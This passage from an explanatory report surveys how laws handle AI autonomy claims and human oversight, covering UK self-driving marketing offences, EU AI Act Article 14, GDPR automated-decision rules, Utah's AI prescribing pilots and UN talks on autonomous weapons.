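- Another business wrote the advertisement, and the accused neither made nor supplied the product and had no reason to suspect an offence.

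Adding a disclaimer does not make a reserved term lawful. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" satisfied the DMV, but it contains a reserved term and would be an offence in Britain if Tesla used it to sell a car without authorisation. None of the five names in the 2019 survey contains a reserved term, including "Autopilot", which did worst. The survey therefore supports controlling names better than it supports this choice of words.

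Section 79 creates a separate offence for names such as "Autopilot". It prohibits any business communication likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A business charged with this offence can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions against confusion, so a prominent warning might help. But it cannot argue that its car can drive itself, because the Act requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot.

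The government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" to this second offence because it considered them broader terms, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). This division is sensible because a company might use "robotaxi" for a service it plans to launch in three years, or for a trial with a safety driver at the wheel, without misleading anyone. If the word were on the list, context would be no defence, whereas under section 79 a court can look at the whole advertisement. The government may still add terms to the list later.

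The reserved words can also be unclear when sellers are permitted to use them. An authorised "self-driving" car may have a user-in-charge, who must take over when asked, or it may carry only passengers, so the person in the front seat cannot tell from the word alone whether they may sleep. ITS UK (2025), a transport technology industry body, supported protecting terms but warned that protected terms could add to the confusion, since automated vehicles will arrive in stages and with a range of functions.

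### Judging claims afterwards or reserving words in advance

California's method resembles section 79, because somebody has to decide whether particular words mislead. Section 78 replaces that decision with a list.

| | Judging the claim afterwards | Reserving words in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each case. The DMV took more than four and a half years from opening its investigation to its decision | Mostly paid once. Britain needed about 19 months from consultation to the start of the ban |
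| Certainty | Low. Tesla could claim that years of official silence meant approval | High for listed terms. A seller can check a brochure against the list |
| Evasion | Harder, because a regulator can examine any wording, picture or video | Easier, because a seller can choose a suggestive word that is not listed |

Enforcing a list still generally means going to court, which reduces its cost advantage. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) points out that the Competition and Markets Authority has stronger powers under general consumer law. It can decide on its own that an advertisement is misleading and impose a penalty of up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

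Both methods also miss some of the claims buyers hear. An owner who posts a video titled "My car drives itself" is not acting in the course of business, so neither British offence applies, even if many people watch it. Britain's combination still looks better than either method alone, because the list settles the plainest cases easily and the confusion offence discourages sellers from switching to a similar word that isn't on the list.

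China acted faster. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed and killed three people, seconds after its driver had taken over from the assistance system. Less than three weeks later, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance, according to a meeting transcript reported by Reuters. "Smart driving" is vaguer than anything on Britain's list, so the Chinese limits cover more ordinary marketing language. But an instruction given at a meeting gives sellers less certainty than a published list with defences.

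Regulators can also influence what sellers say because sellers need their approval. The introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, says that carmakers should not promote them with terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. That wording is weak, but the authorities also decide whether the system may go on sale. When Dutch regulators approved Tesla's system in April 2026, they said that a car with it "is not self-driving". In October, while seeking approval elsewhere in Europe, Tesla began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026) reports that Germany had persuaded Tesla to make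 the change and promised to support rapid approval across the EU.

This worked much faster than California's litigation, but authorities should not accept a new name as a substitute for evidence of safety. A new name makes drivers less likely to misunderstand the system, but it does not make the system better at detecting a stationary lorry.

### "Autonomous" agents and robots

Britain's marketing offences concern road vehicles, so they do not cover the hospital robot or the clinic's purchasing agent. No jurisdiction appears to have a comparable list of reserved words for AI agents or robots. Sellers of these products face only general law on misleading claims, which authorities apply case by case.

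DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalised in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not make such claims without evidence. The order concerned the product's capability and did not establish what a seller must mean by "robot".

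Other cases concern autonomy more directly, but they were brought to protect investors. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. A few months later, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases using AI. They alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines had placed the orders by hand. Customers of either company could have been wrong about who was handling their orders, but the harm in both cases was financial loss to shareholders.

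Britain's list would be hard to copy for AI agents, because its eight words refer to a legal status that a vehicle either has or lacks, and agents have no equivalent. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could provide one, but a law that reserved "autonomous" for agents certified at a given level could still treat the clinic's agent the same as one that can spend without limit.

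The word "autonomous" can also mislead buyers of agents when it is accurate. A driver who believes that a Level 2 car is "self-driving" is wrong about the car, whereas a clinic that buys an "autonomous" purchasing agent may be right that it acts without asking, and still wrongly conclude that its orders need no checking. Reserving the word would not correct that mistake. A regulator could instead require the seller to state what the agent does without approval, for example "places returnable orders of up to $200 without asking, and saves non-refundable orders as drafts". That statement would be much easier to test against the product than the word "autonomous".

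## How do laws on AI decisions require human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to tell the deployer what human oversight the system needs, and to design the system so that people can carry out that oversight. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty, and those that keep products such as lifts and medical devices safe.

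Data protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Its test is whether a human really took part in the decision, rather than whether one could have stepped in, as under the AI Act.

### Article 14 and a hiring tool

Under the main rule, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This includes risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

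Suppose a hospital in Dublin receives 600 applications for ten porter jobs. Its software scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends the top 60 for interview, and a recruiter oversees the software. The EU AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. Article 14 lists five things the recruiter must be able to do.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | At the hospital |
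|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the tool scores short answers badly, and notices if half the applicants suddenly score zero |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it | Training covers the problem, and the screen shows an applicant's answers before the score |
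| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that the difference between 60 and 62 means nothing |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone who scored 40 |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can hold the whole batch before any rejection goes out |

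The stop clause makes sense for office software as well as for the machines it seems to have been written for, once someone has decided what counts as a safe state. For the hiring tool, a safe state is presumably one in which every application stays open and no queued rejection emails go out.

Clause 4(b) is the oddest of the five because it calls for people to remain aware of a tendency in themselves, and awareness does not necessarily change what they do. The provider can at least weaken the tendency through design, for example by hiding the score until the recruiter has read the answers.

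All five clauses are about what the overseer is able to do, and they apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The hospital might comply even if the tool sent rejections by itself while the recruiter watched. It might also comply if the recruiter could override every score but never opened an application that scored below 50.

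### What the provider explains and whom the deployer assigns

An overseer can use these powers only with the right information. The European Commission's *Article 13* therefore requires the provider's instructions to cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, a hospital hiring porters would want to know if the vendor had tested its tool mostly on applicants for office jobs.

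Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital, as the deployer, must follow the instructions and monitor the tool. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

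"Support" may be the most important word in that list, because it can reasonably include time. If a fair reading of an application takes three minutes, 600 applications take 30 hours. A recruiter with one 7.5-hour working day can read 150. Nobody reads the other 450, even if the recruiter is well trained and has a good override button.

Employers may not have thought about this in much detail. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart doesn't show that anyone on it has the time or authority to reject a score.

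### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it is independent of the first. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten and they judge independently, both will be wrong about one false match in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the rate stays at one in ten and the second check prevents no errors. The rate for real checkers would fall somewhere in between, since both may be looking at the same blurred photograph.

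The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide, because police and border forces are among the most obvious users of the technology. Article 26 keeps some protection for people the police look for in recorded footage. Officers generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, at the latest within 48 hours, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of a match.

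### New dates and technical standards

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. For the listed uses, including hiring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for the oversight rule.

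Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that if a system for a listed use is sold before the relevant date, the duties will cover it only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A private hospital that installs the hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't substantially modify it could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody modifies them.

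The hospital's delivery robot is probably machinery, and the amendments took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The European Commission may add AI requirements under the machinery law instead. Lewis Silkin also notes that the amendments relaxed a general duty to make staff literate in AI but kept the competence and training duty in Article 26.

Orrick names trouble with technical standards as one cause of the delay. Standards matter here because Article 14 contains no numerical limits, such as how many cases one person may oversee or how quickly a stop must take effect. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Without one, each provider has to decide what "effectively overseen" means, and the authorities may disagree. The European standards bodies have been drafting a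 standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The amendments also require the Commission to request unified standards, so that a company can satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws by following a single set.

### The right against decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a job can easily qualify. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

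Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". Under EU guidelines, an organisation cannot escape the article by having someone click "confirm", even if a literal reading of the word could allow it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the guidelines' warning against avoiding the article "by fabricating human involvement". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

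Courts have also examined whether human review is more than a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown what those staff knew or were qualified to judge, and regarded their role as little more than symbolic.

Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise one company could produce a score and another could act on it, and neither step would count as an automated decision. Under this ruling, if a vendor's scores settle nearly every rejection at the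 Dublin hospital, the law could treat the vendor as making the decisions.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), safeguards in place since 5 February 2026 let people affected by significant decisions of this kind receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

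The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that human involvement counts as meaningful only if the person has real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. It found that managers had access to every score and answer but were unlikely to look at those of low-scoring candidates. This suggested that the tools did more than support decisions, although most employers believed that was all they did.

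In the ICO's example, a recruitment tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Those rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review everyone. The same recruitment round can therefore include some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not.

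If the hospital with 600 applicants were in Leeds, only the 150 whose applications the recruiter read properly would have had meaningful human involvement in the decisions about them. The hospital would owe the other 450 the safeguards, or it could give the recruiter three more days to read their applications properly. The ICO leaves that choice to employers.

The regulator does not treat choosing the tool's criteria as human oversight, because that happens long before anyone applies. This standard is narrower than what philosophers call "meaningful human control", since a designer can help to satisfy their tracing condition. The difference is reasonable because a rejected applicant needs someone who can change that particular decision, and the designer isn't there to do it.

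A weakness of the method is that a company can avoid the extra duties by adding a person to the decision. Huq points out that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the result. An applicant therefore has fewer specific rights if a recruiter read the form with the score already on the screen than if nobody read it. That is acceptable if the reading was a real safeguard, but applicants usually cannot tell, because they get the same email whether or not anyone read the form.

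For public bodies, Huq points to an older rule that applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. The Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding. An official who signs whatever the machine recommends could breach it.

#### Parliament's committee on the "mere presence" of a human

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new regulator in its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee had heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and about people who did not know that AI was affecting them.

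In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes a committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

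Independence is harder to achieve than authority or competence. A recruiter who sees a red mark before reading an application is already leaning towards "no", even with full authority to accept it. The hospital could have the recruiter judge a random 30 applications without their scores and then compare the two sets of results. This would also show the hospital whether the tool's scores differ from a careful human reader's judgments.

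The government had two months to reply. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Utah's three stages of review

The laws above leave the amount of oversight largely to the deployer. Utah has tried setting it case by case and reducing it as experience builds up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026 the state let Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of skin treatments.

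Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by a physician.

| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can still change |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The rest of the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The treatment of patients in the sample, and the system's later behaviour |

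Early stages like these are good for finding common faults. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 50, the mistake has an 87% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 and a 39% chance among the first 500. Most mistakes that rare would first occur when the physician was reading only a sample. If the sample were 20 of the week's 200 prescriptions, a single bad prescription would have a 10% chance of being in it.

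That may be a reasonable tradeoff for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one. The same numbers would be alarming for a drug whose first dose could kill. Patient numbers are also a weak reason to relax oversight unless somebody looks at what the reviews found, such as whether a hundred patients led to no corrections or fifteen.

The contract behind the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sets other useful limits. It lasts 12 months from the launch. Nolla must follow the safety protocol it proposed and can change it only with every party's written approval. Nolla's advertising may not imply that the state endorses the product, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. A liability clause like this is one way to address the Joint Committee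 on Human Rights' complaint that British law gives technology companies far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers.

Doctors had already objected to an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In an April 2026 letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Six months later the state approved the acne pilot, in which AI starts treatment rather than only renewing it, though for a milder condition.

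### Guidance on AI agents

Most of these rules do not cover the clinic's purchasing agent. Buying gloves is not one of the AI Act's listed uses, and data protection law gives nobody a right to have a human review the purchase because it is not a decision about a person. Governments have mostly relied on guidance for agents of this kind.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define important checkpoints that require human approval. Each organisation decides which checkpoints are important. The clinic's rules for its purchasing agent already include such limits and checkpoints.

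Britain's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications work together on digital matters through a forum called the DRCF. On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as covering each regulator's current work and how existing law applies to such agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

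Under existing law, a firm cannot blame its AI agent. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that an ICO official said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The law is clearer about who is responsible for an agent than about how closely anyone must supervise it.

An earlier paper from the same regulators, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, sets out five levels of autonomy. The law firm Ashurst lists them as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, with the last two still largely theoretical. The "operator" here is the AI, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the user, at the level where the agent has the least autonomy. A firm that reports "operator level" to a regulator should therefore state which scale it is using.

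### What an inspector could check

These rules differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could catch someone breaking them.

| Rule | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design | Whether the override and the stop work in a test | Whether the overseer understands the output |
| Article 13, instructions | Whether they state accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Whether anyone has read them |
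| Article 26, staffing | Names, training records, hours available per case | Whether staff feel free to disagree with the tool |
| Two-person check | Two named confirmations for each match | Whether the second person judged independently |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK test | Which cases a person opened before the decision, and for how long | Whether agreeing with the machine was a judgement or a habit |
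| Utah's stages | Whether approval came before each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions | Whether the physician examined them properly |

Design duties are the easiest to inspect, since an inspector can override a score in the hiring tool and see what happens. But checking the design reveals the least about what staff do when they are busy. The data protection test of meaningful involvement gets closer to that, and simple records can settle the worst cases. If the log shows that nobody opened 450 of the 600 applications, the inspector doesn't need a precise definition of meaningful involvement to find that it was missing in those 450 cases.

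That only works if the software records what the recruiter opened, which a log of the tool's own scores would not show. A hospital that wants to prove its case should ask for such a record when it buys the tool. European employers may need one soon. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post by Privacy Track, which sells privacy software.

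The last column needs a different test. An inspector could add 20 strong applications with falsely low scores to the pile and count how often the recruiter overrides the score. Neither Article 14 nor the UK test sets a pass mark for this kind of check.

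## How much human control do the rules on weapons demand?

People often cannot approve each shot an autonomous weapon fires. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and jamming may cut the radio link to a drone behind enemy lines. Rules on autonomous weapons therefore rely more on operating limits that people set before launch than on approval of each shot.

An autonomous weapon is roughly one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon that waits for approval of each target is therefore not autonomous, and a rule requiring approval for every shot would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

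International humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, also places many of its duties on the people who plan or decide on an "attack", which can include many shots. They must direct it only at military targets, call it off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. They can do much of this before launch if the weapon's possible effects are narrow enough to think through. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, provides an older precedent. Its 1996 protocol on mines requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days. Nobody approves each explosion, so human control depends largely on this time limit.

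### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to mean control over individual attacks. In a memorandum that November, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, the group asked that the people responsible have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. It also asked that a person take a positive action to start the attack, and that those responsible answer for the outcome. It is difficult to settle how much one positive action may start, because an "individual attack" could mean one missile fired at one tank or a week-long search of a province.

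Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) drew together what states and scholars had since put into the idea, and arrived at five elements:

- **Awareness:** people know what the weapon can do and what is happening where they will use it.
- **Weaponeering:** they choose a suitable weapon and settings for the job.
- **Context control:** they restrict where, when and against what it operates.
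- **Prediction:** they can foresee what it will probably do there.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the result.

The five elements depend on each other. Tighter control over the context in which a weapon is used makes up for weaker prediction. For example, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do in a town can still use it at sea, where there is less to predict. None of the elements requires a person to watch the weapon after launch.

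CCW members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired from 2024 to 2026. By 2025 his draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He asked delegates whether, under this wording, people could sometimes exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

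At the last session, in September 2026, the wording became "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, as it explained in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

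In the December 2025 version, human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. That wording matters more than the adjective because it requires as much control as compliance takes, and states disagree about how much that is. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated on the last day of the talks that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control.

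### What changed between December 2025 and September 2026

The GGE on LAWS adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table shows the main provisions in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), the 2026 drafts and the final report.

| Subject | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Final report: a combination "operating together" that is capable of this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
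| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | July draft: use prohibited |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Deleted on 3 September |
| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | States should limit these | Draft of 1 September: kept |
| Use only against military objects | States should ensure this | July draft: deleted |
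| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it disables or destroys itself | Draft of 1 September: kept |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot significantly modify it without human intervention | Draft of 1 September: only a human can change the targets and mission |
| Capabilities, limitations and effects | States should ensure that people understand them | Final report: people can understand them |

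The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit is the strongest of these provisions. Compliance depends on what a commander could foresee about a particular weapon in a particular place, so the same weapon may be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a city. The prohibition was not among the main changes that the chair announced on 3 September, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

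The change of wording in the last row weakens Kwik's element of awareness. The chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the weapon *can* be understood. A clear manual might satisfy the new wording even if no operator has read it. Article 36 (2025) had criticised an earlier draft for not clearly requiring users to adequately understand a system and its potential effects.

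#### Which weapons count

The definition became broader in one respect. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not functionally integrated with it. Under the new wording, sensors and software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review their legality. The chair believed the two wordings meant the same.

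The chair also recorded the group's understanding that "specific group of targets" in the definition means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. A weapon sent to attack six particular tanks may therefore fall outside the definition, but one sent to attack any tank in a valley falls inside it.

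#### How predictable is predictable enough?

Commanders can anticipate a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable, but the group repeatedly failed to agree on the words "adequately predictable". Rain Liivoja weighs the arguments in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Predictability has a basis in existing law, and engineers can test for it. However, it is open-ended, criteria are hard to set in advance, and armies want to be unpredictable to their enemies.

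Liivoja also separates technical from operational predictability. A weapon that recognises the same tank in 99 tests out of 100 is technically predictable, but its operator may still be unable to foresee what it will attack in a valley where farmers are driving unfamiliar machinery. Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires, advice that also applies to "control".

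### A loitering munition under these rules

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army unit wants to use one to destroy air-defence radars and expects to lose radio contact soon after launch. The unit could apply the group's measures as follows.

| Measure | The unit's setting | What the munition still determines |
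|---|---|---|
| Target type | One model of military radar | Whether a signal matches |
| Area | A box of 10 km by 5 km with no town in it | Where in the box it attacks |
| Duration | 30 minutes | When it attacks |
| Number of engagements | One | Which radar, if there are several |
| Deactivation | An abort command while the link works, and automatic disarming after 30 minutes | Nothing, if both mechanisms work |
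| Changes to the mission | The software cannot enlarge the box or add targets | Its flight path inside the box |

Nobody approves the strike, but people have settled most of what can happen. The limits also reduce the chance of a mistake, by an amount the unit can estimate. Suppose the munition mistakes a civilian object for a radar on average once in every 1,000 square kilometres it searches, and attacks the first thing it takes for one. If there is no real radar to find and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful strike is

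P = 1 − e^(−r · A)

where r is the number of mistakes per square kilometre and A is the area searched. For the 50 square kilometres in the box, P is about 5%. If the unit let the munition search 400 square kilometres over four hours, P would be 33%.

Limits on each munition are not enough if the unit launches many. With 20 munitions, each searching its own 50-square-kilometre box, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 63%, even if every munition stays within its limits. The December 2025 text includes a sensible request that states restrict "the scale of the operation", which would cover all the munitions together.

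Even with these settings, the munition will not take into account the people in an ambulance that parks beside the radar after 20 minutes. So the unit has to decide before launch whether a strike would be acceptable anywhere in the box at any time in the next half hour. It can reasonably do that for an empty hillside, but hardly for a busy road. The calculation also depends on r, which desert tests may badly underestimate for a landscape full of farm equipment.

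The rule on changes to the mission also needs interpretation. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human has already authorised. Steering around a hill raises little concern, but if "self-protection" let the munition attack a gun that fired at it, the munition would in effect have added a target type.

### Should a treaty go further than existing law?

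The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants stricter limits than the group accepted. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It argues that such weapons would carry a significant risk of killing civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law protects. Police forces and armed groups might also acquire them.

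For attacks on objects, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it is protected again once it returns to civilian use, and a weapon launched that morning might strike it in the afternoon. A radar is much less likely to change status while the weapon is in the air.

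Both proposals would be easier to check than a general demand for human control, because an inspector could examine a weapon's target profile before its use. Attacks would still kill people, since a munition that targets tanks will kill their crews. The ban on targeting people would also prohibit some uses that a state could justify, such as a weapon guarding an area that no civilian can enter. But the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations.

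Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to negotiate a binding treaty. By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Russia argues that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to add restrictions. It told a preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the form and method, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States also favours voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

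The law does already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. An army that released munitions over a city with no idea what they would hit would break the law today. But the law does not specify how large an area or how long a search is acceptable, so each army judges its own weapons. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A treaty that copied the group's text would only partly fix this, because the text lists kinds of limits but gives no numbers. The ICRC's two proposals would add definite rules.

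### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

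"Judgment" describes decisions made before launch better than "control" does. The unit with the loitering munition exercises judgment when it chooses the box and the half hour, even if it can do nothing once the radio link fails. The word "appropriate" lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation. That is sensible, since defending a ship from missiles differs from searching a valley for vehicles, but it gives outsiders no fixed level to check compliance against.

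The rest of the directive is more specific. Weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or seek further input from an operator. Senior officials must review new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, except for some categories, including certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. In practice, these requirements are close to the UN group's list, and the settings for the loitering munition could satisfy both. The directive has the advantage of an approval procedure, but it binds only the US military, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

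### What the Review Conference decided

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had already called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Even so, supporters of a treaty hoped to use it as a basis for negotiations. Seven countries jointly proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

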